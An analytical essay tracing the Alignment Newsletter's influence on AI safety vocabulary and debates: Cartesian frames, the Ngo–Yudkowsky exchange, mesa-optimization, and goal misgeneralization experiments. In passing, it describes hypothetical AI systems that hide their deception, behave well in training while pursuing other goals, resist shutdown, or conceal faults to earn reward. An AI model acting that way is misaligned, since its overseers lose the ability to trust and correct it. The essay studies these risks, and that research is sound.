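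| Property | Ensure? | Prevent? | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has an umbrella | yes, by taking it | yes, by leaving it | yes |
| The agent stays dry (umbrella or sun) | yes, by taking it | no | no |
| The agent gets wet (rain, no umbrella) | no | yes, by taking the umbrella | no |
| It is raining | no | no | no |
| The umbrella matches the weather | no | no | no |

Leaving the umbrella behind doesn't prevent the agent from staying dry, because the sun may shine. Four worlds give sixteen possible properties, and the agent controls only two of them, having an umbrella and not having one.

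If the agent can look out of the window first, it gets two more options. It can take the umbrella only in rain, or only in sun. It can now ensure that the umbrella matches the weather. It can also *observe* the rain, as Garrabrant defines the term. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options *a* and *b*, it has another option that amounts to "if the property holds, do *a*; otherwise do *b*".

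Garrabrant proved that, except in trivial cases, no agent can observe a property it controls. If an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella, it would have an option that amounts to "if I have an umbrella, leave it; if I don't, take it", which is impossible. Shah gave this argument in words and compared it to the sentence "this sentence is false".

### What issue 127 simplified

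Shah replaced the umbrella with an example that he admitted was unnatural, hoping to make readers think about the rule instead of relying on their intuitions. In it, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets, which are part of the environment, either melt or don't. The world is Hot if both happen, Neutral if only one does and Cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is Neutral or warmer, and it can prevent Hot, but it doesn't control any property.

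The atmosphere's frame is the umbrella frame with two of the four cells merged, which is why the atmosphere controls nothing. If the four outcomes stay separate, the atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight, just as the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. Shah introduced the four separate outcomes in his next paragraph to explain that one can describe the world in more or less detail, but he didn't mention that the extra detail changes what the atmosphere controls, which a newcomer could easily have missed.

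The Alignment Newsletter skipped most of Garrabrant's proofs and the category theory (the mathematics of structures and the maps between them) that he used throughout. Shah also left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive, and explained particular kinds of subagent with everyday examples. In one, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. If you count her first decision as part of the environment, you are left with a smaller agent that carries out a goal it didn't choose. Machine learning researchers build systems with this structure and call it hierarchical decision-making. Shah explained observation for these researchers too, saying that a neural network observes its inputs because training can make its outputs depend on them in any way.

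He left out one strange result that Garrabrant discussed at some length. An agent whose only option is *a* observes everything, because it can always follow the rule "if it rains, do *a*; otherwise do *a*." A powerless bystander therefore counts as observing the whole world, while an agent that decides everything observes nothing. This follows from the definition, but it might surprise readers who think of observing as looking, and including it would have shown them that the word has a special meaning here.

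Shah also left out most of the connections to existing academic work. Garrabrant wrote in his first post that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied, and that his operations on them closely resemble those of linear logic. He also compared a frame to the payoff table of a two-player game, with possible worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. An economist or logician could have started a search from any of these. For background, Shah linked instead to earlier forum writing on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they act in) and on observation. Cutting the mathematics made the issue easier for most people, but it also removed terms that some academics already knew.

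Even so, a patient machine learning researcher could have followed issue 127. Shah defined his terms as he went and gave examples for almost all of them, which he hadn't done in his draft about the eleven proposals. It is less clear why that researcher would have wanted to read it, because Shah warned at the start that the theory was a way to think about agency and shouldn't be expected to provide a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

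LessWrong users gave the issue 53 points, one of the five highest scores in the series, but left no comments. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), an academic paper that Garrabrant co-wrote, later presented part of the framework to philosophers. It relates frames to Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that an agent can make true at will. It also explains that philosophers have mostly studied how to evaluate acts, while this theory is about the acts themselves. A footnote refers readers to Garrabrant's Alignment Forum posts for the full theory.

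This is a clear case of a forum idea reaching academic work, and the footnote even refers philosophers to the forum. But Garrabrant brought the idea to academia himself, so it doesn't show that the newsletter helped. No papers seem to cite issue 127.

### The work Shah left out

Cartesian frames belongs to agent foundations, the theory of ideal reasoners. Shah often left out even good work in this area because he found it hard to understand. In 2019 he gave this as one reason his spreadsheet wasn't a comprehensive database of alignment research. When a reader asked for a periodic list of the most important papers, he suggested starting with someone else's annual review, partly because it might include an agent-foundations paper he hadn't summarized.

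In issue 94, the only item under "Agent foundations" is Jessica Taylor's "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals", which has a link but no summary or opinion. A logical counterfactual is a question about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different, such as what a program would have done if its output had been something else. A reader who didn't already know the term could not have learned it from the newsletter. The next three paragraphs explain an algorithm for imitation learning, using terms like "Wasserstein critic" that would have confused many forum readers but few specialists.

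In his opinion on Cartesian frames, Shah wrote that he judged this kind of theory by whether he could explain its main results without esoteric notation. Garrabrant's theory did very well on this test. Shah had mostly not read the proofs, yet he could reconstruct arguments he found convincing for many of the theorems. The test is sensible for an editor with a deadline, but it counts against good mathematics that is hard to put into words.

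The gap narrowed later. Besides issue 127, the index includes issue 143, on embedded agents that reason about probabilities, and issue 163, on finite factored sets, another theory of Garrabrant's. But the gap affected academics most, because forum regulars could read the posts and ask the authors questions. An academic who relied on the newsletter would have seen a few theories explained at length but had little idea how much else there was.

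### Optimists and pessimists

Issue 171, from January 2022, covered an argument about how hard alignment is. It took place on Discord, in a series of conversations that MIRI hosted in late 2021 and published as logs. In the first, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether people could use AI to make AI safe. Ngo, who had been the newsletter's first additional summarizer, was more hopeful.

Shah set out Yudkowsky's argument in numbered steps. Developers will keep improving AI until they have AGI. Then either it destroys the world or somebody uses it for a "pivotal act" before a careless developer causes that destruction. Either outcome requires plans with enormous effects, and the simplest way to get such plans is "consequentialist" reasoning, which means predicting what will happen, looking for obstacles and finding ways round them. Training selects AI systems for this ability but doesn't determine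 what they use it for, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power. Yudkowsky thought that none of the proposed methods would prevent this.

The Alignment Newsletter (2022) then matched Ngo's suggestions with Yudkowsky's replies:

| Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| AI too weak to destroy the world might help save it, for instance by doing alignment research. | AI that is good enough at alignment research to matter is almost certainly already dangerous. |
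| AI could describe plans without carrying them out. | The plan itself is the danger if people don't understand it. |
| Developers could put constraints on how the AI reasons. | They could, but it is difficult, because constraints tend to weaken the reasoning. The first AGI probably won't be built that way. |
| Developers could aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to a human user. | The same reply applies. |

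Readers could not have got this so quickly from the log, because Shah put each answer next to the point it answered. Yudkowsky later added a note to the log admitting that he had arrived with things he wanted to say while Ngo had arrived with questions, so he seemed to evade some of Ngo's questions.

In the same note Yudkowsky asked people not to describe any point as his "main idea" or "primary argument", because what he said depended on what the other person found hard to accept. He wrote the note on 6 November, after some unsuccessful attempts to summarize the conversation. MIRI gives the same date for the start of his discussion with Shah. They began with summaries of the Ngo debate, including an earlier version of Shah's, which may have been one of the attempts that prompted the request. In the published version, Shah described the steps as "roughly" Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue"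 and didn't call any of them the main one.

A machine learning researcher could have followed the structure of this debate but would have struggled with some of the content. Shah never defined "pivotal act", so someone who read only the newsletter might have pictured a treaty. In the log, Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups would have AGI, and one of them would have to use that time to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. To show how drastic this would have to be, he described tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he added that he wasn't planning to do it.

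The summary also omits an exchange about GPT-3 that a machine learning researcher would have been well placed to judge. Ngo took GPT-3 as evidence that a system can reason without pursuing goals. He thought a system trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having any goals in the world. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked by combining a vast number of memorized, shallow patterns. He expected deeper abilities to come together, much as a system that learns to drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones. He allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, but he didn't think this had much in common with solving alignment. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so his claim about alignment is the one that still matters.

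Shah was one of the optimists, and he kept his own views to the opinion section. He agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger and that people would build systems capable of it. But he thought that measures like Ngo's, even if they didn't solve the problem, could hold off disaster until AI was considerably more intelligent, and that this might be long enough. He also thought that it might take little effort to get the reasoning to serve a good enough goal, and that developers would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether a safe system could do useful alignment research, a question Ngo had also described in the log as decisive for him.

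The issue's other debate was about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano started from Christiano's 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky commented on live. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he left out their replies and listed the ideas behind each view. MIRI published a guide that instead listed the topics of each conversation, which is more useful for finding a passage than for learning the arguments.

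To explain the sudden view, Shah said that a machine missing one of its twenty parts may do nothing until someone adds it, and that a lump of fissile material doesn't explode until it is large enough. Similarly, an AI system that could hide only 95 percent of its deception might not deceive anyone until it could hide all of it. To explain the smooth view, he said that something measurable tends to improve steadily when many people work hard on it. More people were working on semiconductors than on machine translation, and more on translation than on coding assistants, so he expected semiconductors to improve most smoothly and coding assistants least. He also expected early versions of useful AI systems to be bad, as the coding assistant Codex then was, and to attract the effort that would make later progress smoother.

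A machine learning researcher could have understood and disputed nearly all of this. Shah believed all the ideas on both lists to some degree, and he wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of them.

There seem to be no citations of issue 171, course readings that include it, or replies from academics. A paper on the subject would more likely cite the conversations themselves, so the lack of citations is weak evidence. The list of people who took part in the conversations is more informative. Issue 94 had summarized interviews by the research group AI Impacts with five people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Christiano, Shah, Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. One takeaway was that many people wanted researchers with different views of AI risk to discuss their basic disagreements. When MIRI held such discussions less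 than two years later, the participants included Christiano and Shah, who both already wrote for the Alignment Forum. Davis, whom AI Impacts had interviewed as someone outside AI safety, isn't among the participants named in the logs.

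## Whether the newsletter set shared vocabulary: three sets of terms traced

Influence on vocabulary is easier to check than influence on arguments, because the first use of a new term can usually be dated. If the newsletter changed how alignment researchers talked, the effect should show in the terms Shah put in his issue titles. For each term, it helps to know who coined it, when Shah took it up, whether he changed its meaning, who used it next, and where else those people could have come across it, such as in the original paper, a talk or a video.

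Three sets of terms appear close together in Shah's list of issue titles. Issue 58, from June 2019, is about mesa-optimization. Issue 66, from September, divides robustness into capability robustness and alignment robustness. Issue 74, from November, divides the problem of making AI beneficial into competence, alignment and coping with impacts.

### Mesa-optimization and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), as they state in the abstract. A training algorithm searches through possible settings of a neural network's parameters for ones that score well on some objective. The resulting network may itself search, for instance through possible plans, for whatever scores well on an objective of its own. They called the training algorithm the base optimizer and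 a network that does this a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally and explicitly represents the objective that guides the search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition because its designer did the searching, not the cap.

A network's own objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose they train an agent in mazes where every door is red and reward it only for reaching a door. In those mazes, an agent whose objective is to reach doors and one whose objective is to reach red things get the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. If the developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to a blue door, or it may navigate just as skillfully to a red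 object. Hubinger and colleagues called an agent that goes to the red object pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the developers' on the training data but not elsewhere.

They therefore named two problems. Outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-optimizer's objective to match the training objective. One of the cases that worried them most was deceptive alignment, in which a capable system behaves well in training without sharing the training objective.

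Hubinger and colleagues released the work as a preprint and as a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. MIRI's *June 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced the series when its first posts were out, and the preprint is dated 11 June. Issue 58, "Mesa optimization: what it is, and why we should care", followed on 24 June. Shah already knew about the work, since Hubinger and his co-authors thanked him for comments on earlier versions. He began his opinion by saying he was glad the paper had "finally come out".

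Shah explained the idea with tic-tac-toe. If you search through programs for one that plays well, you may first find some that follow rules of thumb, such as taking the center square. Eventually you may find minimax, an algorithm that is itself a search, because it looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best. Shah added that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, might also find a program that searches. He repeated the paper's comparison with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who use birth control.

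Shah's definitions are close to the paper's, with two small differences. He left out the requirement that the objective be explicit inside the system. His definition of pseudo-alignment also makes robust alignment, where the two objectives agree everywhere, sound like a special case of it, while the paper treats them as alternatives. In his commentary, he complained that nobody had a good definition of "optimization", but wrote that a misaligned mesa-optimizer was the source of existential risk that worried him most at the time. The issue has 22 points in his index on the Alignment Forum, more than any of the 57 before it.

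### Issue 67 and the keys and chests

On 7 October, issue 67 led with two forum posts about how to produce an inner alignment failure on purpose. Hubinger proposed training an agent in an environment where several goals would lead to good behavior, then changing the environment to see which goal it had learned. Matthew Barnett suggested a specific environment, a maze containing keys and chests. The agent gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there are far fewer keys than chests, so picking up a key is nearly always worthwhile. Barnett predicted that the agent would develop an urge to collect keys and would keep collecting them in a maze with more than it could use. The human appetite for food, which developed when food was scarce, is similar.

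Shah had written a similar proposal and preferred a more complex setting, such as the game Minecraft. He also disagreed with Hubinger about what to look for. He expected to find only a collection of learned rules of thumb that together made the network look as if it were pursuing an objective, not a part of the network that computed one.

Most of the people who used the new terms that autumn didn't need the newsletter to learn them. Hubinger had helped coin them. Barnett appears to be the Matthew who had started writing summaries for the newsletter a week earlier, and his post came out before issue 67. Shah was covering a discussion among people who already read one another's posts.

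Later learners could find the terms in many other places. *Mesa-Optimization*, an introductory explainer on the EA Forum, recommended a video by Robert Miles and said none of the written explanations was simple enough for a broad audience. Hubinger presented the ideas himself in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a popular explanation and named the 2019 paper as his main source. An audio version is available as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022).

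One learner, Conmy, did leave a record of using the newsletter. In *Motivating mesa-optimization*, he wrote that the AGI Safety Fundamentals course covers the concept early, and that he had struggled to see why it was likely or important. He turned to the newsletter's coverage of the paper, in issue 58, when he discussed the definition of optimization. This is direct evidence that the issue helped somebody think about the term, but he seems to have met the term in the course.

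### Two ways to fail in a new setting

The split in issue 66 came from the same group. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, posted *2-D Robustness* on 30 August 2019. It presented an idea that he and three co-authors had developed while writing the paper but hadn't found a place for. Researchers usually measure robustness with one number, how much worse a system does in unfamiliar conditions. Mikulik pointed out that a system can do badly either because it breaks or because it stays competent but pursues the wrong objective.

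An agent that breaks is mostly a nuisance, but one that competently pursues the wrong objective might, if it is capable enough, resist attempts to shut it down. More robustness therefore isn't always better, since people may prefer a system with the wrong objective to become hopelessly confused when conditions change. Mikulik noted that Paul Christiano had already made a similar distinction between benign and malign failures. Mikulik also admitted that he had no obvious way to measure either of his two dimensions.

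Hubinger and colleagues had also written in the June paper that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not", so Shah had at least two earlier sources when he took up the idea. Issue 66 of the newsletter, published on 30 September, included a summary by Matthew, who thought the distinction helped explain why a failure of robustness could lead to a catastrophe and not just a malfunction.

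In his short opinion, Shah agreed strongly with the distinction and said it was how he preferred to think about mesa-optimization. He wanted to consider only models whose capabilities were robust and whose goal was not, and to leave aside whether a model was searching internally, which he called a "much hairier question". This changed more than the summary did, because it replaced a definition based on what happens inside a network with one based on how the network behaves. A week later, in issue 67, he described competent pursuit of an unwanted goal as an "inner alignment failure".

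In Barnett's maze, a small network that does no searching can learn to walk to the nearest key. Under the 2019 definition it has no mesa-objective, so it can't have an inner alignment problem, but under Shah's definition it clearly has one. A December 2019 forum post made this argument and added that humans probably wouldn't count as mesa-optimizers either, since the brain presumably has no part that explicitly represents a single objective. The author wanted to replace talk of mesa-optimizers with talk of "malign generalization". In a draft for the newsletter, Shah agreed strongly but warned readers that the author had written the post right after a conversation with him, so his agreement was not independent evidence.

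### The wording of issue 66

The pair "capability robustness" and "alignment robustness", in the title of issue 66, is the best candidate for a phrase that Shah introduced. The text of Mikulik's post, *2-D Robustness*, has "robustness in capabilities" and "robust alignment", and Matthew's summary has "robust capabilities" and "robust alignment". But a commenter on the post used the same pair as the title, perhaps before the issue came out, and it is an obvious way to shorten Mikulik's wording.

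The next dated use is from February 2020, when somebody on the forums asked how inner alignment differed from robustness. Hubinger, who had helped develop the idea, replied that the paper had defined inner alignment by the objective of a learned search process, but that a definition in terms of competence and intent was also fairly reasonable. He wrote that "capability and alignment robustness" could diverge even in agents that weren't obviously searching, and he highly recommended issue 66 of the newsletter on the subject. He had apparently read the issue, and he used the wording of its title, but he may have got that wording from his own conversations with Mikulik.

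Only one of the two terms "capability robustness" and "objective robustness" lasted. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, from November 2020, Hubinger defined an agent as capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective in unfamiliar conditions. The behavioral objective is the one the system appears to pursue, judging by what it does. He called the other half of the pair "objective robustness". The next summer, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* used both terms as standard parts of an outline of the field. Shah followed the same usage when he titled issue 153, in June 2021, "Experiments that demonstrate failures of objective robustness".

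Hubinger's definition was hard to pin down. One commenter asked what performing "well" meant. Others saw a deeper problem. If you infer a system's objective from everything it does, you can always find one that its behavior satisfies perfectly, so no system would ever fail at its own objective. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, a reader gave the example of a robot that plans by searching and does badly in a new place because the search is too hard. With enough ingenuity, one could describe it as a perfect planner with a strange goal. The reader thought this went too far and people can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim, for example by training the system a little more and seeing what changes.

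Links to *2-D Robustness* give a rough measure of how the idea spread on the forums. Thirty-four posts link to it, six of which are issues of the newsletter. Of the other 28, five predate issue 66, although one of those is older than Mikulik's post, so its author must have added the link later. Only two more appeared in the rest of 2019, followed by five in 2020, nine in 2021, six in 2022 and one in 2024. If issue 66 had brought the idea to many researchers who then wrote about it, the number should have gone up that autumn. It went up in 2021, after Hubinger had revised the terminology and when other researchers were publishing experiments. But links only show use of the idea by people who wrote forum posts, and most readers of the newsletter probably didn't.

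### From the forums to a conference paper

The experiments are the clearest case of this vocabulary reaching academic work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games. They wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. The paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

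In the game CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. That result is a little different, because the training didn't determine whether color or shape matters.

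Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's maze. They trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, much as Barnett had predicted. They credited him for the environment and Hubinger for the idea behind one of their other mazes.

Their formal definition distinguishes the two kinds of failure by comparing two explanations of what a system did in the new setting. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as a device that follows a rule with no aim. Let *A* be the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, and *D* its probability if the system is a device. If the system earns little of the intended reward, and *A* is greater than *D* on average, its goal has failed to generalize. If *D* is greater, the system has simply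 broken. Applying this definition doesn't require finding a search process inside the network, so it fits Shah's preference in issue 66 better than the strict 2019 definition does.

Langosco and colleagues called the problem an "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper. They replaced this term with "goal misgeneralization", which they took from *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022).

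Shah had contributed to the experimenters' thinking well before that. In a separate forum post about terminology in June 2021, they contrasted an approach based on what objective a model has with one based on how it will behave in new conditions. They attributed the second to Shah, citing a talk and various comments, and thanked him for feedback on their drafts. They avoided calling their results inner alignment failures because readers might think they had demonstrated mesa-optimization, which they hadn't. They hoped clearer terms would help the alignment community talk to machine learning researchers, who already knew about the ordinary kind of robustness failure. In his draft for the newsletter, Shah strongly preferred the approach based on behavior, and again told readers that this wasn't independent evidence.

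The experimenters already had ties to the forum community. Lauro Langosco, the first author, had written a piece about AI policy careers in the European Union that Shah listed in issue 74, a year and a half before the paper. He could have learned the idea from the newsletter, but he was also close enough to the community to find the posts himself.

Others have since adopted the terms. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an attempt to fix the failure in the same game and contains both "goal misgeneralisation" and "behavioral objective", a term already in the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization. The *ML Safety Newsletter* covered examples of goal misgeneralization in its sixth issue. A student rebuilt an environment from the DeepMind paper for an alignment course project, *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), and described it as an instance of both inner alignment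 and goal misgeneralization. The terms were therefore still in use about two years after the newsletter ended, but these examples are too early to show whether researchers still use them in 2026.

### What "alignment" leaves out

The terms in issue 74 came from a slide in a talk that Christiano (2019) gave at a conference for effective altruists and later posted as *AI alignment landscape*. He divided the task of making AI go well into parts. Competence means AI systems are good at what they do, and alignment means they are trying to do what people want. Coping with impacts covers what can still go wrong if they are both competent and aligned.

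A system that runs a power grid might illustrate the difference between competence, alignment and coping with impact. If it forecasts demand badly and causes a blackout, it lacks competence. If it conceals faults because it is rewarded for a clean record, it isn't aligned with its operators. If it works perfectly for a government that uses it to cut off a rebellious city, society has failed to cope with its impact.

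Christiano further split alignment into paying the "alignment tax" and reducing it. The tax is the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. Governments and companies can agree to pay it, and researchers can make it smaller. Further down the slide, he divided the problem of aligning a system that learns into outer and inner alignment, so the terms from issue 58 appeared there too.

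On 20 November, Shah (2019) covered the talk in *AN #74: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, about five weeks after Christiano posted it. His summary consists of one sentence and the slide. In the draft he left under *AI alignment landscape*, he described the summary as "Basically just pasting in the image".

In his opinion section, Shah broadly agreed that the main technical problem for long-term safety was getting powerful AI systems to have the right motivation. A well-motivated system would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so mistakes due to incompetence would matter less. He thought developers might still need verification and similar methods to make sure the motivation was robust. He also expected coping with impacts to take extra work, even though the slide showed no tax there, and he wasn't sure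 the scheme would suit systems that got their power from deduction instead of learning.

The scheme works only if "alignment" has a narrow meaning, under which a system that is trying to help still counts as aligned even if it misunderstands the request or fails at it. Christiano had called this narrow problem "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "AI alignment" instead. But according to *AN #80*, MIRI had also defined an aligned AI much more broadly, as one that produces good outcomes when it runs.

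About a year before issue 74, Shah had defended the narrow sense in a long exchange on the forums. He called it the motivation-competence decomposition. Motivation seemed to him easier to achieve than a perfect specification, because a person can sincerely try to help you without being able to write down your goals or achieve them perfectly. He also thought a slightly wrong motivation would probably do less harm than a slightly wrong specification. He conceded that the idea was imprecise and that little research had yet used it.

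Christiano's main critic thought the narrow definition obscured urgent problems. An AI system might sincerely try to help and still damage its users' values. It might give people power faster than their moral judgment could adapt, offer them irresistible new entertainments, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but very persuasive. Under the narrow definition, these problems would count as failures of competence, which sounds less pressing. The critic also believed that MIRI had used the word in its broad sense first, and felt that adopting Christiano's sense meant accepting his priorities too.

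Shah answered that a well-motivated system would realize it should help people understand their values, and would avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. The critic replied that this was easy to realize but hard to do, and that nobody can say which actions have a high impact without already knowing what people value. The second point is only partly convincing, because some actions, such as killing everyone, would be irreversible on almost any view of what people value. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't settle priorities, but still wanted separate names for separate problems. The critic would have accepted "motivation" as the name for the narrow problem. Defenders of the narrow sense objected that most people who said "alignment" already used it in that sense.

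Shah did not mention this dispute in issue 74, and it never ended. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* complains that people can't agree whether "alignment" means making AI good or making it do what its owner intends, and proposes "goalcraft" for the first and "aimability" for the second. *AI Benefits Post 2* lists six meanings that the philosopher Iason Gabriel had distinguished, from following instructions to doing what is morally right, and adds that a system could be aligned in most of these senses without being beneficial. Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* requires more than good motivation. People have solved the problem, he writes, only if they build superintelligent AI agents, avoid losing control of them, and get the main benefits.

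### Coined, amplified or recorded

Shah's role with Christiano's terms was mostly to record them. He reproduced the slide and credited it to Christiano. Nobody commented on *AN #74* on LessWrong, and the site lists one later post that links to it. At the end of 2020, a forum writer published a detailed map of the field adapted from the same slide, and credited a talk by Christiano and another by Shah. The writer had not heard of the alignment tax before Christiano's talk. Shah had defined the term for subscribers in 2019, and someone who followed the forums closely enough to draw the map is the kind of person who might have learned it from him. But this is only one person, who may have watched the talk before the issue came out.

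Little evidence suggests that Shah coined lasting terms in the newsletter. The best candidate is "capability robustness", but the case for it rests on a title that rearranges Mikulik's words. "Alignment robustness", from the same title, was replaced by a term of Hubinger's. Shah and his DeepMind co-authors did supply a name that other researchers adopted, but in an academic paper three months after the last issue.

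Issues 58 and 66 are better described as amplifying vocabulary than as setting it. Shah put each set of terms at the top of an email to about a thousand people within weeks of its first appearance, and Hubinger and Conmy each referred readers back to one of those issues. It is hard to tell how much this added. The 2019 paper's own posts, MIRI's announcement, and later a podcast, a course and a popular blog also spread its terms, so they would probably have caught on without the newsletter.

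Shah did more to change what "inner alignment" meant than to spread the term. He began to define it by behavior in issue 66, and within two years a forum author and a group of experimenters had adopted the same view after talking to him or hearing him speak. But he also argued for this view outside the newsletter, in comments, private conversations and a talk, and he wrote the *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, which links to Mikulik's post. The experimenters cited his talk and comments as the source of their approach, not an issue of the newsletter. Shah had thought that big, recurring ideas like this one could start an information cascade, and he twice drafted a warning to readers not to count his agreement as a second opinion.

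## What databases built on the summaries show

Counts of papers and posts cover far more of the field than tracing a term, which depends on the few people who happened to record where they found it. Between 2020 and 2022, two groups of researchers used Shah's spreadsheet in compiling large collections of alignment research. Counts from such collections can show what the newsletter covered, whether other people reused it, and how much papers and forum posts differed in subject, but not whether anyone read an item, understood it or changed their work because of it.

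### Papers and posts in the spreadsheet

Each entry in the spreadsheet that Shah's script turned into issues names the place where the item appeared. Shah grouped the entries by topic. The first 99 are about adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets them wrong) and agent foundations. They come from issues as early as the first and as late as the 164th. In this count, an item is academic if it appeared in a journal, at a conference or workshop, or on a preprint server:

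| Topic | Academic | Forum posts | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 48 | 0 | 7 | 55 |
| Agent foundations | 2 | 42 | 0 | 44 |
| Both | 50 | 42 | 7 | 99 |

The total is nearly even only because of which topics come first in the list. These two topics are probably close to opposite extremes, so the sample can't show the mix for the whole newsletter. But it does show how little the two literatures overlapped within a topic. It contains no forum posts about adversarial examples and only two academic papers about agent foundations. Readers had to look outside their own topic to find much of the other community's work.

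One of those two papers, the 2018 preprint "Agents and Devices", shows how little a count reveals about influence. The preprint, which Shah summarized in issue 22, contains the comparison between agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralization. The spreadsheet shows that the newsletter covered the idea three years before they used it, but not whether any of them saw it there.

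Shah was about as likely to summarize an academic item as a forum post. In this sample, 35 of the 50 academic items and 29 of the 42 forum posts, about 70 percent of each, have at least a line of summary. The rest are only links.

Shah's coverage of adversarial examples and agent foundations changed after issue 70, in the autumn of 2019. Only one of the 48 academic items on adversarial examples appeared after that issue, a preprint about altered images that fool monkeys. Hendrycks had written 14 of the 40 summaries on this topic, the last for issue 66, and Shah had already lost his main source of new papers. On agent foundations, 17 of 30 entries had a summary up to issue 70, and 13 of 14 did afterward. "EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles" was among the early posts that got only a link. On these two topics, the newsletter moved toward the forums, though Shah continued to cover academic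 work on other subjects, such as DeepMind's language models.

The entries also differ a lot in size. One paper on adversarial examples and six published responses to it take up seven rows, while Garrabrant's whole series of posts on Cartesian frames takes up one. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of how much space each community's work got in the emails.

### A bibliography that selected by motive

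In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah suggested using the spreadsheet for literature reviews by finding the relevant category and reading the summaries to decide which papers to open. He also warned that the spreadsheet had no content from before 2018. The best-documented use of this kind is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, from December 2020, which they built to help donors compare research organizations and to give future reviewers a base to work from. They listed the newsletter among their sources and pointed readers to the spreadsheet in particular.

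They had more than 1,500 items to classify and kept about 930. To get in, an item had to meet four conditions:

- Concern about the safety of transformative AI motivated the work.
- It had something substantial to say about safety, not just about what AI can do.
- Its intended readers were researchers.
- It met a low standard of seriousness, which any preprint on arXiv would pass. Blog posts also had to be well known in the community.

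The rule about motive shaped the collection most. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper, however useful, that somebody would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI. They said most papers on adversarial examples would fail this test. But a paper could pass without mentioning transformative AI, because they didn't want to penalize authors who had left it out for the sake of appearances. Shah's dissertation is the kind of work they had in mind.

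Researchers' motives are hard to judge from outside. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader named several missing papers, including some by Hendrycks, a regular contributor to the newsletter. One of the compilers added them but called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" and expected a later review to remove them for being too focused on the near term.

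Shah selected papers for their usefulness, whatever their authors' motives. Most of the 48 academic items on adversarial examples would presumably fail the database's test of motive, so the database leaves out much of the academic work that forum readers were least likely to find without the newsletter. Anyone who used it to measure the newsletter's academic coverage would underestimate that coverage.

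### Why the 2020 figures don't show a trend

The part of the database that Riedel and Deibel tried to make complete, papers and other traditional research from 17 safety organizations, came to about 360 items. When they counted the technical work by year, they were surprised to find a drop:

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the safety organizations | 73 | 50 |
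| Papers from all organizations | 92 | 82 |
| Count with web content | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel said their data didn't provide strong evidence that researchers were giving up papers for blog posts, a shift that would have made the newsletter's forum coverage more important to academics. They had chosen the web content haphazardly, and a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. Their wording also leaves it unclear whether 125 and 161 are totals or the numbers of web items alone.

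The compilers had other reasons to be cautious about the drop in 2020. Conference papers accounted for most of it, which suggested the pandemic was a cause, but conference papers on policy and strategy increased that year. Organizations might not yet have heard about their researchers' latest papers, and review articles can't list work that came out after them. These delays would make the 2020 count too low, but they should have affected policy research too. The dating method raised the 2020 count, because when a journal published an old preprint, the compilers changed its date to the year of publication.

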